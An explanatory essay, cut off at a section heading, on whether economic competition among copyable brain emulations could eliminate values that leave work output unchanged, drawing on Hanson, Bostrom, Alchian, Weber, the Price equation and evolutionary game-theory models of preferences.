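# Whether market selection can see values that do not affect output

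## What does it mean for market selection to see a value?

A brain emulation would be a software copy of a particular human brain that could think and work, and that could be copied as easily as any other file. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, model how each small part responds to its neighbours, and run all the parts together on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, report that complete maps of the connections between nerve cells exist only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly, and that the largest mapped sample of human tissue is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Economists and philosophers have nevertheless written about emulations for decades, because copyable workers would compete with one another in ways that human workers never have.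 Some of these writers predict that this competition would eliminate much of what people care about, including play, art, friendship and perhaps consciousness. Whether that would happen depends on which values competition can act on.

An emulation reproduces the processes inside a person's brain, while an imitation only copies how the person behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would either have the memory or report that it did not. An emulation therefore also includes many traits that have nothing to do with any job. An employer who wants a lawyer's skill at drafting also gets her taste in music, because nobody knows which part of the scan to leave out.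 The person whose brain is scanned is the template, and all the copies that descend from one template form a line.

### Copying and wages

The economist Robin Hanson described the effect on pay in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagines a contract lawyer who is already an emulation, and someone who offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage will cover some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, she may agree even if the copy has to start out in debt for its own hardware, since it can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, but each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, and she stops agreeing only when the wage reaches her minimum.

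A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay they will accept for a job. If even a few capable lawyers reason this way and cannot agree to hold back, the wage for all contract lawyers falls to near the lowest reservation wage in the group, and copies of one person then make up a large fraction of the profession.

The running cost, which is the price of the hardware, energy and cooling needed to run an emulation for a given time, is a lower and firmer limit on wages than the reservation wage. Few people today would work for that little, and Hanson grants that their reluctance would stop the fall in wages if values stayed as they are. But he expects the mix of values to change, because templates who accept low pay would leave many more copies than those who refuse it. Wages would then fall to near subsistence, barely above running cost. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book-length treatment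 of the same scenario, estimates that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

A worker who earns four times her running cost can afford habits that a worker who earns only her running cost cannot. Hanson states two of the forecast's conditions in a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes in his Econlib review of the book: enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. If either condition fails, wages could stay well above cost.

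### The prediction

The best-known version of the pessimistic forecast is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition might keep producing more complex and capable systems while eliminating everything people value.

In the first, which he calls the mindless outsourcers, neuroscientists learn to isolate single faculties of an emulated mind and connect them to faculties taken from other minds. An emulation then has little reason to do its own arithmetic, find its own words or, eventually, decide how to live, because it can hire specialist modules that do these things better. Some emulations keep their faculties anyway, but they are less efficient than their rivals and lose ground. The end result may be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

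In the second scenario, all work and no fun, the minds that spread are still conscious, but they give up humour, love, games, art and conversation for constant drab labour. They do so because those pleasures, which helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, no longer bring any advantage. Bostrom does not claim that either scenario will happen, and he sees no strong reason for or against assuming that future conditions will favour them. He is arguing against the confidence that evolution tends towards good outcomes.

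Bostrom also distinguishes two ways of losing the competition. The minds that keep their hobbies and their consciousness might lose their resources to the others until they die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily shrinks. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the resources that went to the others could have supported lives worth having. A reader who cares mainly about whether such lives continue at all will find it much less alarming than extinction.

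Bostrom assumes that the losers in both scenarios lose because what they keep makes them less efficient. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander makes a similar assumption in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He imagines rats on an island who make art until the population outgrows the food supply. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, fewer of its members starve, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and the spread of farming. When competition rewards one thing, those who sacrifice another value to get more of it prosper, and the rest must do the same or disappear. This pattern applies only to values that a competitor can give up for an advantage. Art took time away from foraging, but rats that hummed while foraging and found just as much food would not have been at a disadvantage to the sect.

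Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that any of three conditions might hold back this kind of competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a military advantage for defenders so great that a community could ignore its rivals. If none of them holds, a value's survival depends on whether it puts its holders at a competitive disadvantage, as the rats' art does and the humming does not.

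### Selection as a covariance

Selection "seeing" a value is a metaphor for a statistical relation, and an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 makes that relation exact. Suppose a population of emulations consists of several lines. Let *z* be the amount of some value that a line has, for instance 1 if its members love choral music and 0 if they do not. Let *w* be the line's copying rate, meaning the number of copies it will have next period for each copy it has now. Let *Z* and *W* be the averages of *z* and *w* over all copies now running.

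In the next period each line counts in proportion to its *w*. If the value also changes by Δ*z* within a line during the period, the new average is E(*w* × (*z* + Δ*z*)) / *W*, where E stands for the average over all present copies. Subtracting the old average *Z* and multiplying through by *W* gives the Price equation:

*W* × Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is E(*w* × *z*) − *W* × *Z*. It is positive when copies with more of the value tend to belong to faster-growing lines, negative when they tend to belong to slower ones, and zero when there is no such association. The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any population, but it cannot be used to predict anything until someone supplies the copying rates.

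The first term on the right is selection, and a value is visible to selection when that term is not zero. Shares of wealth can replace shares of the population, though for emulations one should probably track both. Hanson points out that emulations who copy themselves recklessly would become more numerous for a while, then lose out in both wealth and numbers to lines that invested better.

The second term covers change inside a line. Copying would contribute almost nothing to it, since, as Bostrom notes, a technician could check that a copy is identical to the original before running it. But copies keep learning and ageing after that, and he doubts that anyone could foresee all the effects. Hanson expects that once the most willing workers have taken over, values could change further only as fast as people's values shift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. A value could therefore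 disappear without selection acting on it, if every copy of every line slowly lost interest in it.

A positive covariance between a value and the number of copies made does not show that the value caused the copying. Suppose the fastest drafter of contracts happens to love choral music, and employers order a hundred thousand copies of her. The share of lawyers who love choral music rises sharply and the covariance is strongly positive, even though the music did not make her faster. Biologists call this hitchhiking. In sexually reproducing animals, the shuffling of genes eventually separates a useful trait from those that hitchhike with it, but copying an emulation copies all its traits together. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive lines. If so, the first effect of competition on private tastes would be large and mostly accidental, since the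 tastes of a thousand people would replace those of billions.

To find out whether selection acts on a value itself, we have to compare lines that are alike in every other respect. If two equally fast drafters, one fond of choral music and one indifferent to it, attract the same number of orders at the same cost, selection does not act on the fondness for music. How often such a comparison would arise depends on how far engineers can separate the parts of a mind. Hanson assumes that they cannot usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of adjustments, so employers choose among whole people, and a slightly inefficient habit can survive in a very able person as long as nobody equally able lacks it. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, minds can be divided into modules, so anyone could remove the habit and keep the ability, which is partly why his scenario is the more destructive of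 the two.

### One per cent, compounded

Small differences matter because they compound. Suppose two lines start with equal numbers. The first grows by 10 per cent each period, so its *w* is 1.10. The second has a habit that lowers its *w* by 1 per cent, to 1.089. The habit has the value 1 in the second line and 0 in the first. The average copying rate is then 1.0945 and the covariance is −0.00275. The Price equation gives a fall of about 0.0025 in the share of emulations with the habit, from 50 per cent to about 49.75 per cent, which is too small for anyone to notice in one period.

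But the ratio of the slower line's population to its rival's falls by 1 per cent every period. After 100 periods the ratio is about 37 per cent of its starting value, and the slower line's share of the population has fallen from one half to roughly 27 per cent. After 500 periods the ratio is under 1 per cent of its starting value. How long that takes depends on how fast emulations multiply. In *The Age of Em*, the economy doubles in less than a month, and at one doubling a month the 500 periods would last a little under six years.

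The same numbers show how Bostrom's two kinds of defeat relate. After 100 periods the slower line has lost almost half its share, but it has about 5,000 times as many members as when it started, so it is losing only as a fraction of the population. Growth at 10 per cent a period could not continue for 500 periods, however, because it would multiply the population by more than a hundred billion billion. Once the supply of hardware stops growing, one line can expand only if another contracts, and a persistent 1 per cent handicap then shrinks the slower line until it goes extinct.

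Now suppose that the habit has no effect on growth. Both lines have the same *w*, the covariance is zero, and the odds change only through drift, which is change that comes from chance and not from selection. The simplest model of drift, from the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, holds the population size fixed and lets each copy in the next period descend from a random member of the present one. In a population of a million, the share of a habit that starts in half the copies would typically move by about half a percentage point over 100 periods, compared with the 23 points lost to the 1 per cent handicap over the same time. Drift also has no preferred direction. It will eventually eliminate one of the two lines, but each is equally likely to survive, and with a million copies this takes more than a million periods on average.

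These figures assume a million independent copying decisions in each period, which may be far too many. If a thousand buyers each order a thousand identical copies, the effective number is closer to one thousand, and typical drift over 100 periods rises to about 15 points. Drift and selection then become hard to tell apart because, as a rule of thumb, chance outweighs any handicap much smaller than one divided by the number of independent decisions. A market concentrated among large buyers could lose a harmless taste by chance or keep one that is a slight handicap.

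Market selection can act on an output-neutral value, one that leaves the quantity and quality of a worker's product unchanged, if the value adds to running cost or alters the pay that the worker demands. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a similar case, a 1960s experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman let strands of viral RNA copy themselves in dish after dish of raw materials. The strands no longer had to infect anything, and over many rounds they lost most of their length. The discarded stretches had become useless, and they were a disadvantage because longer strands take longer to copy. Sotala takes this as a picture of what competition may do to human nature.

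### Four kinds of value

Hanson uses "values" for all preferences, desires and moral convictions. This broad definition still leaves out consciousness, which disappears in Bostrom's first scenario and which people prize in a mind whether or not the mind has any view about it. If we include consciousness, we can sort what might be lost into four kinds and illustrate each with Hanson's contract lawyer.

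Some of her values show in her work. For example, she will not draft a clause meant to mislead the other side, and clients can tell. This value can lead employers to order more or fewer copies of her, depending on whether clients pay more for a scrupulous lawyer or go to one who will write what they ask for.

Her love of choral music is a private taste, a preference about things other than work. A client who receives a sound contract has no obvious reason to care what its author listens to. Whether such a taste is neutral depends not only on its effect on her contracts but also on what it costs to satisfy and how it affects the wage she asks for.

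She also values leisure, and would accept a lower income to keep her evenings free. Even the emulations of *The Age of Em*, whom Hanson describes as workaholics, work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, so they still have free time. But her hardware produces nothing for clients during her hours off. The question is how much growth her line gives up for her evenings, and whether she can pay for them out of her own wage without pricing herself out of the market.

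Last, there is her inner experience, what it feels like to be her as distinct from what she does, such as her absorption in a difficult negotiation. Hanson observes that an emulation must act as if it feels, whether or not it does, because it must act as the original brain did. If a copy with no inner life would produce the same contracts at the same cost, selection would not favor either one. This leaves open whether a copy with no inner life is possible, and whether it would be cheaper to run.

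## Why might a market be blind to motives?

Two emulated lawyers both refuse to draft a misleading clause, one because she thinks it wrong and the other because she is afraid of losing clients. If both refuse every time, their contracts are the same, and a client has no reason to order more copies of one than of the other. Social scientists have argued for more than a century that markets reward what people do, whatever their reasons. They were writing about firms and human workers, but some of their assumptions fit emulations better than they fit firms.

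### Results without reasons

Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, begins with a problem in the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. A manager who does not know the future cannot tell which action will earn the most. Each action has many possible outcomes, and the one with the higher average return may also carry a greater risk of a large loss. Alchian therefore asks what would happen if firms acted on any motive at all, or at random. Those that made a profit would survive and those that made losses would disappear, however they had chosen their actions.

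He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago by car, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road it is can predict that only the travellers on it will still be moving after a while, although none of them planned ahead. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers on that road will start moving again without having changed course. Someone who saw only the survivors might think they had planned ahead.

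The same reasoning applies to hiring. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he does not adjust his workforce. Alchian argues that the average number of workers per unit of capital will fall anyway, because firms that already used fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The businessmen may all be telling the truth about their intentions, but an economist who relied on their answers would predict the wrong outcome.

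To survive in Alchian's account, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. A costly habit that all competitors share therefore puts none of them at a disadvantage. A firm can also survive by luck. In a calculation that Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if heirs took over the game, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may have survived by luck alone, and luck might equally explain the success of a line of emulations that had grown large.

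In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable course. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which grow densest on the sunny side, as if each leaf had calculated where it would get the most light. A theory that assumed the leaves did calculate would predict their positions well. A firm may really be acting from habit or by chance, but it gains resources and expands if its behaviour happens to be close to the most profitable, and loses resources if not.

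Alchian did not go so far. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection of papers on evolutionary logics of strategy and organisation points out that his argument implies only that the survivors are better than their rivals, and they may still not be very good. Even so, mainstream economists value his article as a defence of profit maximisation, while evolutionary economists credit it with reviving their approach, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early career.

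Whether Friedman or Alchian is right affects how many motives can survive. On Friedman's view, a motive lasts only if it leads to roughly what a profit-maximiser would do. On Alchian's, an owner who gives up some profit for the sake of craftsmanship can stay in business as long as no rival is more efficient. Both views allow for different aims behind the same behaviour. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives the examples of firms that pursue market share, low costs or high quality. Whichever of these aims produces profits will spread, even if nobody in the firm is trying to maximise profit.

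### The people capitalism needs

The sociologist Max Weber had already applied the idea to people in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905). He wrote that modern capitalism "educates and selects the economic subjects which it needs". A manufacturer who ignores its rules fails, and a worker who will not adapt to them loses his job. Weber was writing about the conviction that earning money through diligent work is a moral duty, but he denied that capitalism in his own day needed anyone to hold it consciously, as long as they conformed.

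Weber's main example is Benjamin Franklin's advice to tradesmen. Franklin wrote that a creditor who hears your hammer at five in the morning will wait another six months for his money, but if he sees you at a billiard table during working hours, he will ask for it the next day. The creditor hears the same hammer whether the tradesman loves his work or fears his debts. Weber observes that, on Franklin's reasoning, appearing honest should be as good as being honest wherever the effect is the same, although he thinks Franklin's own character shows that Franklin meant more than this.

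Other motives do change what an employer can observe. Weber describes a mower who earns 1 mark per acre and mows 2½ acres a day. His employer raises the rate to 1¼ marks to get him to work harder. The mower could easily mow 3 acres and earn 3¾ marks, but he mows only 2, because that now earns him the 2½ marks he is used to. A man who wants as much money as he can get might also have mowed 2½ acres at the old rate. At the new rate he would mow 3, so the employer could tell the two apart by their output. A motive that doesn't affect output at one wage can therefore affect it, and become visible to selection, at another.

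Weber also saw that selection cannot explain where a way of life comes from. Whole groups had to live by the capitalist ethic before it could win out over others. In Massachusetts, which preachers and seminary graduates helped to found for religious reasons, people were complaining of calculating profit-seekers as early as 1632. Capitalism remained less developed in some of the southern colonies, although large capitalists founded them for business. In these cases, motives determined what the market could select from. In an emulation economy, the motives of the people who agreed to a scan would matter in the same way, because competition can only select among the templates that exist.

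### What selection needs

Natural selection among firms requires differences between them, successful behaviour that persists and spreads, and enough time for the differences to add up. Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that economists who appealed to selection had not explained how successful behaviour lasts or passes from one firm to another. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, but if a firm makes money without knowing why, its rivals cannot easily learn to do the same. A pricing habit that suited last year's market may fail this year, after the firm has used its profits to expand. Winter added that weak competition puts little pressure on inefficient firms. A reader's comment on the Fresh Economic Thinking article argues that selection works quickly when conditions are stable and feedback is fast,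 but can otherwise take very long or fail altogether.

This is a serious objection to Friedman's claim about ordinary firms, since a firm that changes its managers, products and methods every few years reliably passes on little. The objection has less force for emulations. Copying a worker copies her habits, including those that neither she nor her employer understands, so nobody has to work out why she is good at her job. Time would also be less of an obstacle at the growth rates Hanson expects.

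A shop can copy another shop's prices without copying the owner's reasons for setting them. Copying an emulation of the owner would copy her reasons too, so even motives that had no effect on success could spread along with the traits that did.

### Preferences that guide choices

These arguments leave open which motives would remain after selection had run for a long time. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a kind of model that can answer this, called the indirect evolutionary approach. In such a model, members of a large population play a game in pairs, and each player chooses the action that best serves their preferences about the outcome. Each outcome also has a material payoff, which stands for offspring in biology and could stand for new copies or wealth among emulations. Types of player with higher material payoffs become more common, however well the outcomes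 satisfy their preferences.

Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt place this approach between two older ones: pure rational choice, which takes preferences as given and has no room for selection, and direct evolutionary models, in which individuals do not choose at all. The approach is useful here because it separates preferences from payoffs. A modeller can let a player care about anything, then check whether caring about it reduces the number of copies she leaves.

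The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Suppose two emulations work on a joint project, and each can either share what she learns (cooperate) or keep it to herself (defect). The table gives the material payoffs, with the first player's listed first. We can think of these payoffs as extra orders for copies.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
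| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish player defects whatever her partner does, since she gets 5 instead of 3 if her partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if her partner defects. Now suppose a player also cares about her partner. She gives her partner's payoff a weight *a* and maximizes her own payoff plus *a* times her partner's.

If she expects the partner to defect, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so she will cooperate only if 4*a* is greater than 1, which means *a* must be above 1/4. If she expects the partner to cooperate, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so *a* must be above 2/3.

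When *a* is below 1/4, then, she defects whatever she expects her partner to do. A player with *a* = 0.2 cares about her partner and would give up 1 unit of payoff if her partner gained more than 5, but that exchange is never available in this game. She makes the same choices as a selfish player and earns the same payoffs, so selection cannot act on her concern. Above 2/3 she always cooperates, and against a defector she earns 0 where a selfish player earns 1. Between 1/4 and 2/3 she does the opposite of what she expects her partner to do. She cooperates with defectors, because she gives up little relative to what they gain, and defects against cooperators.

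Suppose that a fraction *q* of the population cooperates and that nobody can tell in advance who will. On average, a cooperator then earns 3*q* and a defector earns 1 + 4*q*, so the cooperator always earns 1 + *q* less. As the share of players who always cooperate shrinks, players with intermediate weights come to expect defection, which leads them to cooperate, and their share starts to shrink too. Eventually only players with weights below 1/4 are left. If those weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1/4 at the start, they still would be at the end, apart from drift.

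The 1/4 threshold comes from the payoffs in this game. If a favour takes one minute and saves a colleague an hour, anyone with *a* above 1/60 will do it, including the player with *a* = 0.2. Her concern for others now affects her choices and, in principle, her copying rate, but the effect on copying might be too small to matter. One favour in a working month of 160 hours takes about 0.01 per cent of her time, and if buyers make only a thousand independent copying decisions in each period, chance has more influence than a handicap of that size.

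### What follows when nobody can see preferences

Ely and Yilankaya proved a general result of this kind in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (1997; journal version 2001). In their model, players' preferences can differ from their material payoffs, but selection acts only on the payoffs from the actions players take. Play across the population must then form a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only her own action. Under some weak additional assumptions, play must form a perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind that holds up even if players occasionally make mistakes.

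If play is not a Nash equilibrium, some action in use earns less than another would. Suppose a few newcomers arrive whose preferences make them always take the better action. Nobody can see that their preferences are unusual, so nobody treats them differently, and they earn more than the players who take the worse action. The newcomers multiply, so the original pattern of play was not stable.

The theorem describes a population's behavior and does not imply that the survivors are selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma they all defect, as selfish players would, but some care a little about their partners and others do not care at all. This result is close to Friedman's "as if" claim. The setting meets Winter's objection by assuming that new preferences keep appearing, offspring inherit them exactly, and selection has unlimited time.

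### What changes when others can see them

In the argument for the theorem, nobody treated the newcomers differently. If players can recognise one another's preferences, that step fails.

Suppose a few players prefer to cooperate with anyone who shares this preference and to defect against everyone else. If they make up 1 per cent of a population of defectors and always recognise each other, they earn 3 in one encounter out of a hundred and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.02, while the defectors earn 1. The newcomers' share of the population therefore grows, and their advantage grows with it. This strategy is called the "secret handshake", from work by Arthur Robson in 1990. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised the point in 2007. As *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises their result, if preferences of every possible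 kind can arise, stable play must be efficient, because newcomers like these can invade any inefficient population. In the prisoner's dilemma above, universal cooperation is efficient but universal defection is not.

Recognition does not help a player who cooperates unconditionally, because a selfish partner who knows that *a* is above 2/3 will defect and collect 5. Recognition helps players whose motives give others a reason to treat them better, and those motives need not be kind. Guth (1995, *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*) found that players with an incentive to retaliate when harmed can be more successful, even though retaliating cannot undo the damage.

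In bargaining, a motive can change what someone earns without showing in her own choices. Suppose one emulation proposes how to divide a fee of 10 and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept 1, so a partner who knows this will offer her 1. A responder who would rather get nothing than less than 4 will be offered 4 if her partner knows this. An observer would see both responders accept every offer, but the second earns 3 more because her pride changes what her partner offers. If partners cannot tell the two kinds apart and most responders care only about money, she is offered 1, refuses it and earns nothing.

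Effects like these are common enough that Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, conclude that in almost every game, evolutionary arguments fail to justify the assumption of payoff maximisation. This directly challenges Friedman, but only to the extent that people's motives are visible to those they deal with.

Dekel and his co-authors found that a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences can destabilize otherwise stable patterns of play, even if players rarely get it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing her action, is stable however often the signal appears.

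The secret handshake illustrates why errors matter so much. Suppose the cooperative newcomers always recognise each other but mistake 1 per cent of defectors for their own kind, earning 0 each time. If they are 1 per cent of the population, they average about 1.01 and do better than the defectors, who average almost exactly 1. If they are only 0.1 per cent, they average about 0.99 and decline, because they meet too few of their own kind to make up for their mistakes.

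An emulation's motives would probably be easier to infer than a human stranger's. A partner who has dealt with a few hundred copies of one lawyer has a good idea of how the next copy will behave, and two copies of the same template could probably recognise each other with few mistakes. The models above pair players at random, but copies might work mainly with one another, which could favour some moral preferences that do badly among strangers. In both respects, an emulation economy would be further than most human markets from the conditions of Ely and Yilankaya's theorem. More of a worker's motives would affect how others treated her, so selection could act on more of them.

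Even so, selection would be acting on how she is disposed to behave. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that the indirect models assume players who always choose what best serves their preferences, given their beliefs about the other player. If a model also allows players who commit to a course of action, caring about others is no longer the only stable disposition. An emulation who refuses low offers out of pride will get the same offers as one who refuses them by a fixed rule, if their partners know how each will respond.

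The theorems therefore support the fairly narrow claim that selection does not act on a difference between two motives if they lead to the same behaviour, including the behaviour that other people expect in situations that never come up. Pride in bargaining does not meet this condition when partners can recognise it. The two reasons for refusing to draft a misleading clause meet it only if the frightened lawyer would also refuse when she was sure that nobody would find out, or if clients never learn that she would draft it. The models also assume that material payoffs depend only on actions, so two workers who act alike earn the same, and the expense of any extra hardware needed to sustain a motive is left out.

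## How can a value that leaves output unchanged still affect who is copied?

Two emulations who draft identical contracts may not cost their employer the same. The profit from one hour of an emulation's work is

profit = *p* − *c* − *d*

where *p* is the price of the hour's output, *c* is the running cost, and *d* is whatever pay the emulation demands above running cost. If employers order copies wherever the profit is highest, a value affects copying whenever it changes any of these terms. An output-neutral value usually leaves *p* alone, but *c* and *d* can still move.

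A value that seems to leave output unchanged can still affect how often its holder is copied. It may affect output in a way nobody has noticed. It may raise the cost of running her or change the pay she asks for. It may make her refuse to be copied, or to end when the job is over, however profitable she would be. Employers, customers or lawmakers who find out about it may also treat her differently, even if it doesn't affect her work.

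In the examples that follow, an hour's output sells for 1.00. In a crowded market of the kind Hanson forecasts, running a worker for that hour costs 0.95, so an employer whose workers ask for nothing extra keeps 0.05.

### Effects on output that nobody noticed

If choral music keeps a lawyer cheerful, and cheerful lawyers negotiate better, then her taste for it does affect her output. In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) looked for a link between happiness and sales among the 1,793 people who sold broadband and other services by phone for the British company BT. Every Thursday for six months, each of them was asked by email how happy they had felt that week, and they answered by clicking one of five faces. The researchers matched the answers of 1,157 workers to company records of their weekly sales.

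Comparing happy and unhappy weeks cannot show whether mood affects sales, since good sales may themselves make people happy. The researchers therefore compared the effects of weather across BT's 11 call centres, which ranged from near-windowless warehouses to buildings with glass over more than half of their outside walls. Callers from anywhere in the country reached whichever worker was free, so rain over one centre had little to do with the mood of its customers. Gloomy weeks lowered both mood and sales in the centres with many windows, but neither in those with few.

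From this the researchers estimate that one extra point of happiness on a scale of 0 to 10 raises sales by about 12 per cent, or roughly three more sales on a weekly average of 25. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from less than one extra sale to about six. When they compared each worker's happier weeks with the same worker's sadder ones, the difference was only 1.4 per cent. They argue that this smaller figure is biased downwards, but acknowledge that the larger one applies to people whose mood responds to what they see through the window. The effect of a lasting taste could be close to either figure or different from both.

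Even the smaller figure would matter to an employer of emulations. If output rises by 1.4 per cent and running cost stays at 0.95, profit per hour rises from 0.05 to 0.064, an increase of more than a quarter. A 12 per cent rise in output would more than triple profit.

Most of the gain came from happier workers turning more calls into sales. They answered only slightly more calls per hour, took no fewer breaks and worked no more overtime. The effect also depended on the job. It was strong when workers had to persuade existing customers to sign a new contract, and negligible when they only took orders. A taste that lifts a lawyer's mood might therefore win her more orders if she negotiates, but make no difference if she mostly fills in standard forms.

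The study is evidence about mood, whatever its cause. If engineers could improve an emulation's mood directly, a lawyer who loved music would have no advantage over an equally cheerful one who did not, and competition would favour the cheapest way of keeping workers cheerful. BT's workers also only reported how they felt, and the study does not show whether the feeling itself helped them sell, apart from the brain processes that went with it.

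Other tastes may be copied only because skilled people happen to have them. Hanson expects productive emulations to tend to be married, religious and early risers, among other things. Some of these traits may help people work, while others are merely common among people who are good at their jobs.

### What a pastime adds to the running cost

Suppose two drafters are equally good, but one keeps a simulated garden running beside her desk, which adds 2 per cent to her running cost. If her running cost is 0.95 an hour, the garden adds 0.019 and cuts her margin from 0.05 to 0.031, a loss of nearly two fifths. If her running cost is 0.50, the garden adds 0.01 and cuts her margin only from 0.50 to 0.49.

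If each line spends everything it earns on running more copies of itself, the line with the garden falls 2 per cent further behind in every round of earning and spending. At a running cost of 0.95, an hour's income pays for about 1.05 hours of further work, so the line without the garden needs between 13 and 14 rounds to double. At a running cost of 0.50, it doubles in one round, and the line with the garden is only 2 per cent behind by then. The last row of the table is the top of Hanson's range for wages, where an hour's work brings in four times its running cost.

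| Running cost | Margin without the garden | Margin with the garden | Size of the slower line, relative to its rival, when the rival has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.031 | 77% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.745 | 99% |

The calculation leaves out the fall in prices as both lines grow, which would hurt the slower line further in a crowded market. If the price of an hour's output fell from 1.00 to 0.96, the line without the garden would still earn 0.01 an hour, while the line with it would lose 0.009.

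A wide margin does not protect the gardener if a single employer is choosing between the two lines and cares only about profit, because he will always order the cheaper one, whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.019. But where workers earn well above their running cost, she can buy the garden out of her own pay, and the employer then has no reason to prefer her rival.

Employers would also notice small differences in cost more easily than small differences in output. Hardware and electricity are easy to meter, so a 2 per cent difference would appear on the first bill. It might take years of disputes to establish whether one lawyer's contracts are 2 per cent better than another's. A pastime that improved a lawyer's work by slightly more than it added to her cost could therefore still lose her orders.

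Some pastimes would cost far more than others. Hanson expects emulations to spend their free time in very comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings, but he thinks filling them with intelligent characters would usually be too expensive. A companion who can hold a conversation needs about as much computing as another worker, while a landscape needs only a little. A liking for company could therefore double *c*, unless the companions have jobs of their own, whereas a liking for scenery would add very little.

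### Does private thought cost anything?

Much of what people value needs no equipment. A lawyer might run through a Bach chorale in her head, or say a prayer, while she waits for a client. This adds to her running cost only if her brain does more work when she thinks about Bach than when she thinks about something else.

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, even at rest. In *The Brain's Dark Energy*, a 2006 article, the neurologist Marcus Raichle estimated that responding to the demands of the moment may add as little as 0.5 to 1 per cent to the brain's total consumption. Particular regions become more active during a task, but they add to a constant, high level of activity.

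An emulation that modelled the brain neuron by neuron would probably show the same pattern. In the simplest design, the computer recalculates every cell and connection at every step, so the amount of computing depends on how many parts the model has and how fast it runs, whatever the brain is thinking. In a more economical design, the computer does most of its work when a cell fires, so a more active brain would cost more to run. But if the brain's total activity changes as little as its energy use does, the cost would still be nearly constant.

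Suppose that a private thought did raise total activity by 1 per cent. Hanson expects emulations on the most efficient hardware to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling. The rent would not depend on what they were thinking, so the thought would add about half a per cent to the bill, and in the crowded market the margin would fall from 0.05 to about 0.045. That loss would be noticeable, but the estimate is too high because it compares the thought with rest. A rival who is not thinking about Bach is thinking about something else, so her brain is about as active.

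The chorale could still take up the lawyer's attention. If it slows her drafting, it lowers her output. If she saves it for the evening, she needs hours in which her hardware earns nothing. If she turns to it while waiting for a client, it takes no attention or time away from her work.

The argument depends on running the whole brain. If engineers learned which circuits a person uses only for music, they could leave them out and make a cheaper emulation. An emulation that kept the circuits would then pay for the capacity for music, however much or little she used it. If they took up 2 per cent of her hardware, they would cost her as much as the garden did. The viral strands in Spiegelman's experiment lost their unused stretches for a similar reason.

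It is uncertain how much engineers could save this way, because the regions that process music also process speech and other sounds, and a lawyer needs those. Hanson thinks engineers might enlarge or shrink particular regions, but he considers emulations unlikely to lose any major human capacity and more likely to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting. In a whole-brain emulation, a weaker inclination would save almost no hardware, so any advantage it gave a worker would have to come from longer hours or lower pay. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, by contrast, even the most private thoughts would depend on circuits that somebody has to pay for.

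### Who will do the work for less?

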